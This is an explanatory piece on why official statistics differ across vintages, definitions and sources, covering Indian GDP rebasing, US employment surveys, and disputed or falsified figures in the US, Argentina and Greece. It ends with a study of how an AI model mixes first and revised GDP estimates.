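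Figures with the same base year may still not be comparable. PIB lists three successive new-series values for April to June 2025: 80.32, 80.44 and 80.00 trillion rupees. It names the first as the relevant one for comparison, which would give growth of 9.9 percent. The official 10.3 percent uses 80.00, which is from the same vintage as the 88.27 it is compared with. *GDP revisions result of new, improved indicators, not correction of errors* (Mondal, 2026) reports the government's position that the August update changed neither the base year nor the methodology. All three values are therefore labelled "base 2022-23" and can be distinguished only by publication date.

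Assistants should take the same care with growth rates. Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026) reports real growth of 7.9 percent for July to September 2026, against 8.1 percent a year earlier. In February, MoSPI had put that earlier rate at 8.4 percent. An assistant that relies on its memory of the February figure would report a slowdown of 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.2.

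The error can be harder to spot in longer comparisons. Sinha writes that nominal growth since 2018-19 has averaged 9.0 percent a year, down from 9.5 percent in the old series. But the new series started in 2022-23, so it had no value for 2018-19. He appears to have measured growth from an old-series figure to a new-series one. An end point 3.3 percent lower reduces annual growth over seven years by about half a percentage point, which matches the difference he reports. He may be right that the recovery from the pandemic was weaker than previously thought, but this calculation can't establish it, because a revised 2018-19 figure might be lower too.

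### Splicing

Splicing carries a new series back into years that only the old one covers. It multiplies each old value by the ratio of new to old in a period o for which both exist:

spliced(t) = old(t) × new(o) / old(o).

Some changes can be handled exactly by rescaling the old series. If a price index with 2015 = 100 stands at 125 in 2020, dividing every value by 1.25 gives an index with 2020 = 100. Growth rates stay the same because only the scale has changed.

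India's two series overlap for several years, so we can test a splice against MoSPI's published figures. With 2024-25 as the overlap year, the ratio of the new value to the old is 318.07 / 330.68, or 0.962. Multiplying the old 2022-23 value of 268.90 trillion rupees by this ratio gives 258.7 trillion. MoSPI's actual figure in the new series is 261.18 trillion, so the splice is only 1 percent too low, which is good enough for a rough idea of the economy's size.

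Splicing is less accurate for growth. Multiplying every old value by the same number preserves the old growth rates, so the spliced series still shows nominal growth of 12.0 percent in 2023-24, compared with 11.0 percent in the new series. A splice of real GDP would show growth of 9.2 percent instead of 7.2 percent. It would therefore look like a continuous new series but hide how the new sources and methods had changed growth. The error would be larger for Nigeria. Splicing back from 2013 would overstate 2010 GDP by 19 percent, because the new series was 1.89 times the old one in 2013 but 1.59 times in 2010.

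The ratio for the total is also wrong for most of the parts. Applying it to the old 2024-25 value for trade, hotels, transport and communication gives 50.6 trillion rupees, while the new series has 40.0 trillion. Using separate ratios for agriculture and mining, industry, and services removes about a fifth of the error in total value added for 2022-23. The new series has 237.6 trillion rupees for that year, while a splice from 2024-25 gives 236.9 trillion with one ratio for the whole economy and 237.0 trillion with the three separate ratios.

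An official back series can do better because the office has the underlying data and can run the new method on old years. MoSPI plans to recalculate GDP back to 2011-12, at least in part, and to splice the earlier years, back to 1950-51, at a detailed level. It has left the exact method to an advisory committee. The press note gave December 2026 as the expected date, and Business Today's *All data sources in public domain* (2026) reported in September that the series was still due by the end of the year. Once the series is out, an assistant should use it instead of any splice of its own.

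### New definitions

In June 2025 the World Bank changed its definition of extreme poverty by raising its international poverty line from $2.15 a day to $3.00. The old line used 2017 prices and the new one uses 2021 prices. The increase was larger than inflation alone would explain, mainly because poor countries had raised the national poverty lines from which the Bank derives its own. The Bank's estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty for 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million.

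Both numbers describe the same year, so the difference of 125 million does not mean that anyone became poorer. The Bank added new Indian survey data at the same time, which lowered the count, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the new line either. The Bank also recalculated earlier years with the new line, so comparisons over time should use one line throughout instead of splicing the two series.

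England's count of COVID-19 deaths shows why splicing an old series to a new one can fail even over a few months. Until August 2020, Public Health England counted everyone who died after a positive test, no matter how much later. Someone who tested positive in March, recovered and died in a road accident in July would have been counted. On 12 August the agency began counting only deaths within 28 days of a positive test, and England's total fell from 42,072 to 36,695.

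That is a cut of 13 percent overall, but the effect varied over time, so reducing every day's count by 13 percent would be wrong. In the first weeks of the epidemic, nobody had tested positive more than 28 days earlier, so the two definitions gave the same count. By the summer, many people had recovered from an infection and some were dying of other causes, while few were dying of COVID-19. The old definition therefore inflated the later figures most and hid part of the decline. However, the 28-day rule leaves out people who died of the disease after a longer illness. Neither definition gives the true count, so an assistant has to name the definition along with the number.

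### When two values may be compared

Taking both values from the same vintage prevents most of these mistakes, including all the mixed growth rates for India above. But a single vintage can still contain a break. The US household survey has one in January 2026 that produces a false fall in employment.

Two values are comparable if they come from the same vintage of the same series, use the same definition and the same kind of prices, and have no uncorrected break between them. An assistant should use two vintages only to answer a question about the revision itself.

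If the values fail this test, an assistant must say so, name what changed between them and avoid presenting the difference as a real change. It should then offer the nearest valid comparison. Suppose that, before MoSPI publishes the back series, someone asks how much India's economy has grown since 2015-16. The assistant can answer that real GDP grew by 24 percent between 2022-23 and 2025-26 in the August 2026 vintage, and that MoSPI has not published comparable figures for earlier years. If it splices on the old series to extend the comparison back to 2015-16, it should call the result its own estimate and warn that growth before 2022-23 is still measured by the old method.

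## Why do two official sources give different figures?

On 6 November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published two figures for US employment in October, 159.3 million and 163.6 million, in the same release. The smaller figure comes from the payroll survey and counts jobs. The larger one comes from the household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, and counts people who have work. Neither figure was a mistake or an outdated estimate.

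An assistant that finds two such figures should compare seven fields before it calls them contradictory.

| Field | Payroll survey | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Being paid by an employer | Working, or being temporarily absent from work |
| Population covered | Employees outside farming, of any age | Civilians aged 16 and over, including farmers and the self-employed |
| Reference period | The pay period that includes the 12th | Usually the calendar week that includes the 12th |
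| Unit and prices | Jobs (no prices involved) | People (no prices involved) |
| Seasonal or other adjustment | 159.3 million adjusted, 160.3 million unadjusted | 163.6 million adjusted, 164.2 million unadjusted |
| Method | Sample of 119,000 employers, corrected yearly to tax records | Sample of 60,000 households, weighted to population estimates |
| Vintage | 6 November, revised on 4 December | 6 November, not revised in December |

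A mismatch in one field, such as seasonal adjustment, can change the gap considerably. The household figure is 4.3 million higher than the payroll figure when both are adjusted, and 3.9 million higher when neither is. Comparing the unadjusted household figure with the adjusted payroll figure gives a gap of 4.9 million.

### From people to jobs

The household survey gives a higher figure because it includes groups that the payroll survey leaves out, such as farmers, nannies and the self-employed. These groups add up to 12.1 million people, about three times the gap. Second jobs narrow the gap, because someone with two employers counts as one person in the household survey and two jobs in the payroll survey.

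The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a version of the household series that accounts for both differences. The bureau's *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* describes the method, which starts from unadjusted data and applies seasonal adjustment at the end. The October release contains most of the inputs, so a reader can follow the calculation approximately.

| October 2026, not seasonally adjusted | Thousands |
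|---|---|
| Employed people, household survey | 164,183 |
| Minus agriculture and related work | −2,537 |
| Minus other self-employed people without an incorporated business | −8,832 |
| Minus other unpaid workers in family businesses | −69 |
| Minus workers in private households | −614 |
| Plus people with more than one job | +9,009 |
| Approximate household figure on the payroll definition | 161,140 |
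| Jobs, payroll survey | 160,277 |
| Remaining difference | 863 |

Two inputs are missing from the release. The full method also subtracts employees on unpaid leave, and it adds only those multiple jobholders whose main job is as an employee outside agriculture. Both would lower the household figure, so definitions explain at least 3.0 million of the 3.9 million, or 78 percent.

Differences in definition may explain more than the whole gap. If 1 million employees were on unpaid leave and half a million of the multiple jobholders were mainly farmers or self-employed, the adjusted household figure would be 159.6 million, about 0.6 million below the payroll count. An assistant with access to the bureau's database should use the finished series instead of this reconstruction.

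The remaining difference comes from sampling error, other survey errors and flaws in the conversion. The conversion adds a job for an office worker who is a self-employed taxi driver at weekends, although the payroll survey would not count the taxi work. Some independent contractors also describe themselves as employees in the household survey. Both flaws make the converted figure too high. People who change employers within a pay period can appear on two payrolls, which can raise the payroll figure instead. The bureau does not know how much the surveys' different reference periods affect the gap.

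Error in the payroll level probably accounts for a small part of the remainder. The preliminary benchmark revision for March 2026 was −79,000 jobs, which American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* describes as smaller than the historical average.

Sampling error matters much more for monthly changes. In October, the household survey showed a gain of 463,000 and the payroll survey first showed 165,000. At the bureau's usual 90 percent confidence level, a monthly change must be about 650,000 to be statistically significant in the household survey, compared with 122,000 in the payroll survey. If the two sampling errors are independent, the margin for the difference between the changes is √(650,000² + 122,000²), or about 661,000. The difference of 298,000 is well within that margin.

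In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey showed 22,000 more people in work, while its payroll survey showed 6,000 fewer jobs. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Why the surveys diverged in 2026

Differences over several months are harder to dismiss as sampling error. Malay Mail (2026) reported in May that payrolls had grown by 304,000 since the start of the year, while employment in the household survey had fallen by 1.37 million. The two surveys' estimates of the change in employment differed by almost 1.7 million.

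Most of that difference comes from the break in the household series in January 2026. Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year* (2026) explains that the survey works like an opinion poll. Answers from a sample are weighted to represent the population, so new population estimates change the result even if every answer stays the same. The new estimates lowered the household employment figure by about 1.43 million in January. Excluding that change, household employment rose by about 62,000 between December and April. The difference from the payroll survey then shrinks to 242,000, which sampling error could easily produce.

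Haver Analytics attributes the large adjustment to lower immigration. A smaller population can't be the only reason, because the new estimates reduced the adult population by just 231,000. The change in the population's make-up mattered more. According to bureau text reproduced in MishTalk's *Nonfarm Payrolls Jump by 115,000 in April, Employment Declines by 226,000*, the estimates also moved 1.2 million people into the group outside the labour force.

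The same break affects American Action Forum's *The Household Survey Story of Employment*, which contrasts a gain of 506,000 payroll jobs between June 2025 and June 2026 with a fall of over 1 million in household employment. Removing the January step turns the fall into a rise of up to about 400,000. The correction is rough because the old population estimates may have become less accurate during those twelve months. For longer comparisons, the bureau has an experimental series that spreads the changes in the population estimates over earlier years.

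That experimental series is easy to confuse with "Employment Adjusted to CES Concepts", which converts a count of people to the payroll definition, a count of jobs. MishTalk gives the code LNS16000000 for the experimental series, but that code belongs to the adjusted one. An assistant that copied it would correct for the difference in definitions when it meant to correct for population estimates.

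Some of the divergence remains even after both corrections. In October, Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) charted a household series that used the payroll definition and smoothed population estimates. That series was growing more slowly than payrolls and was still below its January 2025 level, while payrolls were above theirs. An assistant can report this difference without choosing a cause for it.

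### GDP and gross domestic income

GDP adds up spending on what a country produces, and gross domestic income (GDI) adds up what people and businesses earn from producing it. In principle the totals are equal, because every dollar spent on output is income for somebody. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates them from different data, so they differ, and it publishes the gap as the "statistical discrepancy".

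GDP and GDI are meant to measure the same total, so the gap between them, unlike the gap between the two employment figures, is entirely measurement error. In the summer of 2024, estimates of annualised real growth for the second quarter were 3.0 percent from GDP and 1.3 percent from GDI. Some analysts saw the lower figure as a warning of a weaker economy. In September the bureau raised its estimate of GDI growth to 3.4 percent and left GDP growth at 3.0 percent. The gap had come mostly from incomplete income data.

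The bureau generally considers GDP more reliable because its sources are more timely and complete. It also publishes the average of the two, which is legitimate because both estimate the same quantity. The case for averaging is strongest when their errors are largely independent, because the errors then partly cancel.

### National and international GDP figures

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank take most of their GDP data from national statistical offices, but their figures often differ from the national figures for the same year. In India's case, differences in several fields can cause the discrepancy at once.

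The first reason is the reference period. Both organisations label India's fiscal years by the calendar year in which they begin, so "2025" means April 2025 to March 2026. Someone who compares that figure with the ministry's figure for 2024-25 is comparing different years, and the two nominal values differ by 8.6 percent for that reason alone.

Currency conversion can matter as much. At a hypothetical rate of 85 rupees to the dollar, India's nominal GDP of 345.47 trillion rupees for 2025-26 is $4.06 trillion, while at 90 it is $3.84 trillion. International databases also publish GDP at purchasing power parity, which converts currencies according to what they buy in their own countries. If 20 rupees bought as much in India as a dollar buys in the United States, the same GDP would be $17.3 trillion. That figure is useful for comparing volumes of output, but it isn't a correction of the figures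 converted at exchange rates.

The third field to compare is vintage, meaning which release of the data each source uses. A database that still holds India's old series shows nominal GDP for 2025-26 about 3 percent higher than the new series does. For recent years, the IMF may also show its staff's estimate or forecast where the national office has not yet published a figure. An assistant should check whether a figure is labelled as an estimate or forecast, because the same row can contain both forecasts and outcomes.

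### The UK Labour Force Survey

We have assumed so far that each source measures its own concept reasonably well. Users lost that confidence in the UK's Labour Force Survey, which supplies the country's unemployment rate, as its response rate fell from roughly 40 percent before the pandemic to under 20 percent in 2023. In October 2023 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the survey's usual estimates. As a stopgap, it extended the last survey levels using growth rates from tax records and from the count of people claiming unemployment benefits.

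The survey returned in February 2024 with new weights and the label "official statistics in development", which means quality is still a concern. Many economists compared it with the tax records, which showed stronger employment. In November 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, combined tax data with other sources and estimated that the survey was missing about 930,000 workers.

Tax records could not replace the survey on their own. They count employees on payrolls but don't show who is looking for work, so they can't be used to calculate an unemployment rate. They also leave out many self-employed people, which is why the think tank needed other sources. Its estimate of 930,000 depends on those sources and on population figures, so it is evidence of a problem rather than a measured error.

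In December 2024 the ONS weighted the Labour Force Survey to newer population estimates, which raised the estimated number of people in work but changed the rates much less. It also said that a replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, might not be ready until 2027. The status of these figures has changed several times, so before quoting a UK unemployment rate, an assistant should check their current status and which survey they come from. It should also compare employee numbers with the tax records.

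### A procedure for reconciling two figures

An assistant can handle all of these cases in the same order:

1. **Match the fields.** Fill in the seven fields for both figures, using the technical notes where the headline page is silent. If a field is still blank, the assistant doesn't yet know whether the figures conflict.
2. **Remove avoidable mismatches.** Look for versions with the same reference period, seasonal adjustment, prices and vintage. Often the office has published them a few tables further down.
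3. **Convert where a published bridge exists.** The household series on the payroll definition is one, and an official exchange rate is another. A partial reconstruction is acceptable if the assistant labels it as its own estimate and gives the missing inputs.
4. **Compare the remainder with the error.** Use the margin for the quantity in question, since a margin for a monthly change does not apply to a level.
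5. **Report what is left as unexplained.** If the remainder is larger than the known errors allow, the sources do conflict, and the answer should give both figures.

An assistant must never average figures that measure different things. The average of the two October employment figures, 161.5 million, is a count of neither jobs nor people. A self-employed plumber would count as half a unit in it, and a teacher with a second job in a shop as one and a half.

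### When to prefer one source

The wording of the question often determines which survey to use. The household survey is the right source for "How many people have work?" and for any question about unemployment or self-employment. The payroll survey is the right source for "How many jobs did employers add last month?", and it also has the smaller sampling error.

The payroll survey is usually the better guide to whether employment is growing over a few months. Econbrowser's *QCEW and Measures of Nonfarm Payroll Employment* (2026) gives the household series less weight because it is more volatile, and finds that tax records also show flat payroll employment in 2025. The bureau corrects the payroll survey to those same records, so the two sources are not fully independent. But at the time, the correction covered only the period up to March 2025, so their agreement over the rest of the year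 is informative.

An assistant should normally prefer the national statistical office's figure for one country's GDP, because the office is the original source and usually has the latest revision. A single international database is better for comparing several countries, even if some values are slightly older, because it applies the same currency conversion and price basis to all of them.

The date on a page doesn't reliably show how old its data is. A database can show a new update date when only one country's data has changed, and a new article can repeat a figure from an old release. Official pages can also contain old figures. The bureau's page comparing its two employment surveys, last modified in February 2025, gives the significance thresholds for monthly changes as 136,000 and 600,000, while the October 2026 release gives 122,000 and 650,000. An assistant can rely on that page for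 the definitions but should take the thresholds from the release.

One office can also revise two series at different times. On 8 January 2027, the bureau will publish new seasonal adjustments to the household data, which may change up to five years of figures. The payroll benchmark follows in February. Between those dates, the latest jobs release will combine revised household figures with payroll levels that have not yet been benchmarked.

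## How can a routine revision be told from a manipulated figure?

On 25 November 2026, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. The next morning President Trump called the earlier figure "fake". Governments have falsified statistics before, so an assistant can't dismiss such a charge just because an official body published the number. But most such charges can be tested, and it helps to first identify the kind of dispute.

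| Situation | What the evidence shows | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation without evidence | Someone alleges manipulation, and nothing supports it | US growth in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Dispute about method | Specialists disagree over whether a known method gives the right answer | India's growth after 2011 |
| Demonstrated falsification | Independent evidence contradicts the figure, and no honest method explains the gap | Argentina's inflation, 2007–2015 |
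| Weakened rules | A government removes protections, but nobody has shown that the regular figures are false | The US Commerce Department since August 2026 |

One figure can belong in two rows. Trump attacked a GDP estimate from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the bureau's parent, the Commerce Department, now protects that estimate less well.

### The charge against the GDP figure

Trump (2026) called the change a "massive, and purposeful, error" and asked why the agency had not issued the correct number before the 3 November midterm elections. In another message that day, he said the correction was a record and had come three weeks late. Hanson (2026) checked these claims for Newsweek in *Trump calls GDP "fake." His White House called it a surge*.

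The lateness is the easiest to check. The bureau's release of 20 February listed 25 November as the date of this estimate, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gave the same date in October. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists ten GDP releases from February to October 2026, each with the date of the next one, and the bureau kept all ten dates.

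The revision of 0.9 percentage points was larger than the average of about 0.5, but the bureau has made larger ones. At the same stage of the process, it changed its estimate for the last quarter of 2008 from −3.8 to −6.2 percent. Brown (2026), in *Trump demands investigation into GDP data revisions*, adds an upward revision of 1.2 points for the second quarter of 2020, during Trump's first term. A full count is more informative than a few extreme cases. The economist Justin Wolfers used archived estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia to count every revision since 1965. Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, found one at least as large as this in 32 of the previous 239 quarters, which is 13 percent of them, or about one every two years.

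The number did not come out before the election because much of the information behind it did not yet exist. According to Hanson, the bureau attributed the increase mainly to a revised price index for software, revised retail data and new energy figures. It also lowered its estimate of health care spending because a Census Bureau survey for the quarter had arrived.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) allows the 0.9-point revision to be split between spending and prices. Growth in current dollars went from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, so about two-thirds of the revision came from higher estimates of spending and about a third from lower estimates of price increases. The same release put growth in real gross domestic income at 4.4 percent, close to the new GDP figure. The income figure is good support for the higher spending estimates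 but doesn't confirm the lower price estimates, because the bureau also uses the GDP price index to adjust income for inflation, so an error in that index would affect both measures.

The alleged motive is also hard to reconcile with what the bureau published. On 30 September, less than five weeks before the election, it raised its growth estimates from 1.5 to 2.2 percent for the second quarter and from 2.1 to 2.5 percent for the first. Officials who wanted voters to see a weak economy would have had a reason to hold those revisions back. The White House had celebrated the 3.4 percent as the strongest pace in a year.

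*Trump Offers No Evidence to Support His Claims of 'Fake' GDP Figures* (Gore, 2026), published by FactCheck.org, reaches the conclusion in its title. Release dates and averages can't prove that no official had bad intentions. But Trump's claims that can be checked are wrong, and the new data are enough to explain the revision.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Trump had gone further in August 2025, when he fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, over a jobs report he called "rigged". The report put July job growth at only 73,000 and lowered the figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake' and demands an investigation* (2026).

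He also said that McEntarfer had faked job numbers before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, citing two overstatements, of 818,000 and 112,000 jobs. But the bureau announced the cut of 818,000 on 21 August 2024 and the cut of 112,000 on 1 November, four days before the vote. An official rigging the figures for Harris would hardly have published both corrections while they could still hurt her.

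Rigging the payroll count would also take many people. In EconoFact's *The cost of politicizing economic statistics*, Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, and the economist Michael Strain call it extremely difficult. By long practice, the commissioner sees the monthly figures only after the staff have finished them. A false monthly estimate could go undetected for a while, but the yearly benchmark against insurance records would reveal a false level unless someone falsified those records too.

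Groshen and Strain are also among the economists who estimated that the firing cost almost $20 billion in GDP and over 30,000 jobs. Effects of that size are too small to observe directly in the data, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how a loss of trust affects the economy.

Fair criticisms of the jobs data begin with the same revisions. Horrigan (2025), who heads the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, is concerned about what the size of the revisions means about the economy, but rejects the charge of manipulation and argues that the bureau needs more resources. McEntarfer told a podcast from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, that response rates are declining everywhere, though from a higher starting point in the United States than in Europe, and that as commissioner she had tried to draw attention to the dangers of underfunding. Marketplace's *Why trustworthy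 data is so important in the US economy* (2025) reports that the Labor Department's internal watchdog opened an investigation into how the bureau collects data on jobs and inflation.

Weak data and partisan manipulation would produce different patterns of error. If too few employers answer in time, first estimates will miss by more than they used to, whoever is president. If officials are helping one party, the errors should change direction when the other party takes power. Later figures show that the bureau overstated job growth in the year to March 2024, under President Biden, and again during 2025, when Trump was in office for all but the first weeks. The errors did not change direction, which fits a measurement problem much better than partisan manipulation.

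### India's growth after 2011

In *India's GDP Mis-estimation* (2019), Arvind Subramanian, the Indian government's chief economic adviser until 2018, argued that official statistics overstated India's growth between 2011-12 and 2016-17. The official rate was about 7 percent a year, and he estimated the true rate at about 4.5 percent.

He examined 17 indicators of activity, such as electricity use, vehicle sales and rail freight. Most of them rose and fell with official GDP growth before 2011, but many did not afterwards. He then compared India with about 70 other countries, using the usual relationship between GDP growth and growth in credit, electricity use, exports and imports. India fitted the pattern before 2011, but after that its official growth was about 2.5 percentage points a year higher than the pattern implied. He interpreted this gap as overstatement.

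He thought the likely cause was the methods introduced with the 2011-12 base year, including how statisticians removed price changes from manufacturing output. He described the changes as technical work by specialists, much of it done under the previous government, and did not accuse politicians of ordering them.

The statistics ministry replied that it followed accepted procedures and international standards. In a longer rebuttal, the prime minister's economic advisory council objected that the indicators covered too little of services and agriculture and that Subramanian had left out tax data. He had excluded them because changes in tax rules made the revenue figures hard to compare. The academics Ashima Goyal and Abhishek Kumar disputed his statistical results in *Indian Growth Is Not Overestimated* (2019).

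The central question is whether the link between the indicators and GDP should have stayed the same. Suppose that electricity use and output have always grown at the same rate. If an economy then shifts from steel to software, output can grow by 7 percent while electricity use grows by 4. Subramanian's kind of comparison would show a gap of 3 points, although the official figure was right. It would show the same gap if both had grown by 4 percent and the office had reported output growth of 7. Because the comparison doesn't establish which explanation is correct, his evidence is a good reason to examine the method, but the estimate of 2.5 points is much less secure.

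The 2026 series addressed part of the complaint by introducing double deflation in manufacturing, but it has not settled the argument because it doesn't cover the period in dispute. The promised back series could properly test the complaint if it recalculates those years from the original data instead of splicing them.

### Argentina and Greece

In early 2007, Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistical office. Over the following years, official inflation stayed far below what households, provincial statistical offices and private economists found. The government had a financial reason to prefer a low figure, because payments on some of its bonds rose with the index.

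The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the index without INDEC's help. He wrote software that copied prices every day from a large supermarket's website, and built his own index from them. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he reported that between October 2007 and March 2011 online prices rose by about 20 percent a year, while the official rate was about 8 percent. Compounded over almost three and a half years, those rates amount to an increase of about 86 percent in his index and 30 percent in the official one.

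A gap like that could have an innocent cause, since supermarket websites cover only some of what people buy and online prices might rise faster than others. So Cavallo made the same comparison in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where his indexes came close to the official ones. If online prices were a poor guide to overall inflation, his indexes should have differed from the official ones in those countries too. The results from other countries make his evidence much stronger than a critic's rival estimate.

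The government's conduct also suggested manipulation. In 2011 it fined private consultancies that published higher inflation estimates, and opposition members of Congress began to publish an average of such estimates under their own names. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for inaccurate data on inflation and GDP, the first time it had done so to a member. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government began to rebuild INDEC. INDEC now tells users to treat the statistics it published between January 2007 and December 2015 with reservations.

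Greece shows that an honest correction can look like manipulation. In 2009 its government first forecast a budget deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP for that year. After an election, the new government raised the figure to 12.5 percent, and by April 2010 the official estimate was 13.6 percent. Andreas Georgiou became head of the Greek statistical office that August and raised it again in November, to 15.4 percent. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, accepted his figures after repeatedly refusing to vouch for Greek data in earlier years.

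Greek prosecutors nevertheless charged Georgiou with harming the country by inflating the deficit. Courts did not uphold that accusation, but in 2017 one convicted him of breach of duty for not putting the figures to a vote of the office's board, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. European statistical standards make the head of the office solely responsible for deciding on methods and releases, so he was following them when he didn't hold a vote. A prosecution is therefore poor evidence that a statistician's numbers are wrong.

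Anyone who looked only at revisions would have misjudged both Greece and Argentina. Greece's reliable figure came from one of the largest revisions in recent European statistics. Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, did not normally revise its monthly index, so the false figures produced no suspicious revisions.

### Weaker rules at the Commerce Department

On 19 August 2026, the US Commerce Department replaced its scientific integrity policy, which covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Census Bureau. It did not announce the change. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* compared the two versions. The January 2025 version prohibited suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. The new one omits this rule, along with the ban on interfering in data collection and analysis without scientific justification.

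In his newsletter, Platypus Economics, Wolfers published his own comparison, *The sentence that used to protect*, which counts ten mentions of "inappropriate influence" in the old policy and none in the new one. The old policy also required an annual public report on complaints and investigations, and a full-time career official to oversee scientific integrity. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), any senior employee can hold that post, and the holder reports to the Deputy Secretary, a political appointee. Agencies that handle complaints under their own procedures now report on them confidentially to this officer twice a year.

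The new order applies to political appointees as well as career staff and still bans falsification, which it defines to include omitting results so that the record becomes inaccurate. Wolfers therefore goes too far when he concludes that political suppression of a finding is now allowed. The order also leaves other laws unaltered, including a 2018 act under which a federal regulation requires statistical agencies to be impartial, gives them control of their methods and release dates, and mostly bars the department from editing their releases. Wolfers himself calls this regulation a guardrail that is still standing. The more serious loss is in enforcement, because the people who would have to act on a complaint are now closer to the people it might concern, and the public will no longer see how many complaints there are.

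In *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn’t*, Wolfers (2026) still trusts the agencies' published figures because there is no evidence that they are fake. His one exception is a Census Bureau report on noncitizen voting in the 2020 election, issued the day before the new policy took effect. It claimed that 24,000 noncitizens had voted but listed no authors or methods. Wolfers calls it a lie, and Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, told NPR that the bureau's career experts had not been involved.

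This exception shows why an assistant should consider how a figure was produced as well as which office published it. The report had the Census Bureau's name on it but did not come out of the process that produces the bureau's regular series. An assistant that trusts everything on a statistical office's website would have accepted the report, but distrusting the whole office because of one bad report would have meant rejecting good figures on income and population.

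### Six kinds of evidence

The evidence that mattered in these cases points to six things to check, three of which concern the opportunity to manipulate a figure. The first is whether the office announces its release dates in advance, because it then can't hold back bad news without anyone noticing. The second is whether it publishes its methods and sources, which lets outsiders look for a step that makes no sense. The third is whether it is legally independent, which makes it harder for a minister to order a particular result. A weakness in any of these shows only that someone could have interfered.

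The size of the revision, independent measures and an outside audit are more direct evidence about the number itself. Size is the weakest of the three, as Greece and Argentina show. An independent measure is strongest when it uses different raw data, comes from people the government doesn't control, and has matched official figures in other places or periods. Auditors can examine records that nobody else outside the statistics office has seen, but audits usually come late.

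| Evidence | US growth, third quarter of 2026 | Argentine inflation, 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-announced schedule | Good: the date had been public since February | Little help: monthly releases continued |
| Size against past revisions | Ordinary: one in eight quarters had a revision at least as large | No help: INDEC did not normally revise the index |
| Published method | Good: the bureau named the data behind the revision | Bad: outsiders could not reproduce the index from what INDEC published |
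| Independent measures | Fairly good: income data agreed, but the same bureau compiles them | Bad: online prices rose more than twice as fast |
| Legal independence | Weakened: the regulation remains, but the department cut its own protections | Bad: the government removed the official in charge |
| Outside audit | None published for this estimate | Bad: the IMF censured the country |

Adding up the rows to get a score would be a mistake, because one independent measure as well tested as Cavallo's should outweigh a perfect record of punctual releases. In the Argentine case, the two easiest checks, schedule and revision size, would have shown no sign of a problem. For the US estimate, the evidence about the number is good and the doubts are about the bureau, so an assistant can use the 4.3 percent figure while watching for changes there.

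### What these checks can't detect

A small, steady bias would be very hard to detect. Suppose officials lowered every first estimate of US growth by 0.3 percentage points, and the second estimate corrected it. Revisions between the first and second estimates have a standard deviation of 0.59 points, so the average revision over n quarters has a standard error of 0.59/√n. The bias would exceed twice the standard error only after 16 quarters, a full presidential term. If officials falsified the later estimates as well, the bias would never show up in the revisions.

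Governments can also mislead people without publishing a false number. Platypus Economics cites Venezuela, which stopped publishing inflation figures as its crisis deepened, and Brazil, which moved its daily COVID-19 release to after the evening news and withdrew the cumulative totals. A Cato Institute essay on McEntarfer's firing adds that a government can change or spin a report's format to please a political boss. A release calendar can reveal a missing publication, but none of the six checks tests whether a summary leaves out the most important result.

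A change of method that is open, defensible and convenient is harder still to judge. In June 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis changed how it measures some prices, including those of computer software. In an August letter questioning the bureau's director about the changes, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that economists expected them to lower recent readings of core inflation, which excludes food and energy. The checks can establish when the bureau announced the new method and whether it applied it to earlier years, but not why it chose that method. To judge the reason, an assistant has to look at whether specialists had recommended the change before anyone knew whether it would raise or lower the figures.

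Finally, the best evidence takes years to arrive. Cavallo's paper and the IMF's censure both came in 2013, six years after the falsification began. An assistant answering a question about Argentine inflation in the spring of 2007 would have had little evidence except the removal of the official in charge. A similar dismissal took place in the United States in August 2025, and no falsified jobs figure has come to light since. Such a dismissal is a good reason to look for independent measures early, but it doesn't show that the next figure will be false.

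## What do AI assistants get wrong about revised figures?

An assistant can explain a revision only if it gets the published figures right. Several groups have measured how often assistants get them right, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025. One experiment directly tested whether a model could tell first estimates from revised figures, and the model largely mixed them together.

### A blend of two vintages

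In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, for US real GDP growth in individual past quarters. The model had no search or other tools, so it had to rely on training data that ended in April 2024. The researchers used one prompt to ask for the fully revised figure and another to ask for the figure as first published. In both, they told the model to give a single number even if it was unsure. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

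They then tested which published figures the answers followed. If M(t) is the model's answer for a quarter, E(t) the first estimate and L(t) the latest one, the regression looks for the weight w that best fits

M(t) = w·E(t) + (1 − w)·L(t) + error

over the quarters from 1980 to 2019. A model that kept the two figures apart would have w = 0 when asked for the revised figure and w = 1 when asked for the first estimate.

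| Figure requested | Weight on the first estimate | Weight on the revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully revised | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| First estimate | 0.66 | 0.34 |

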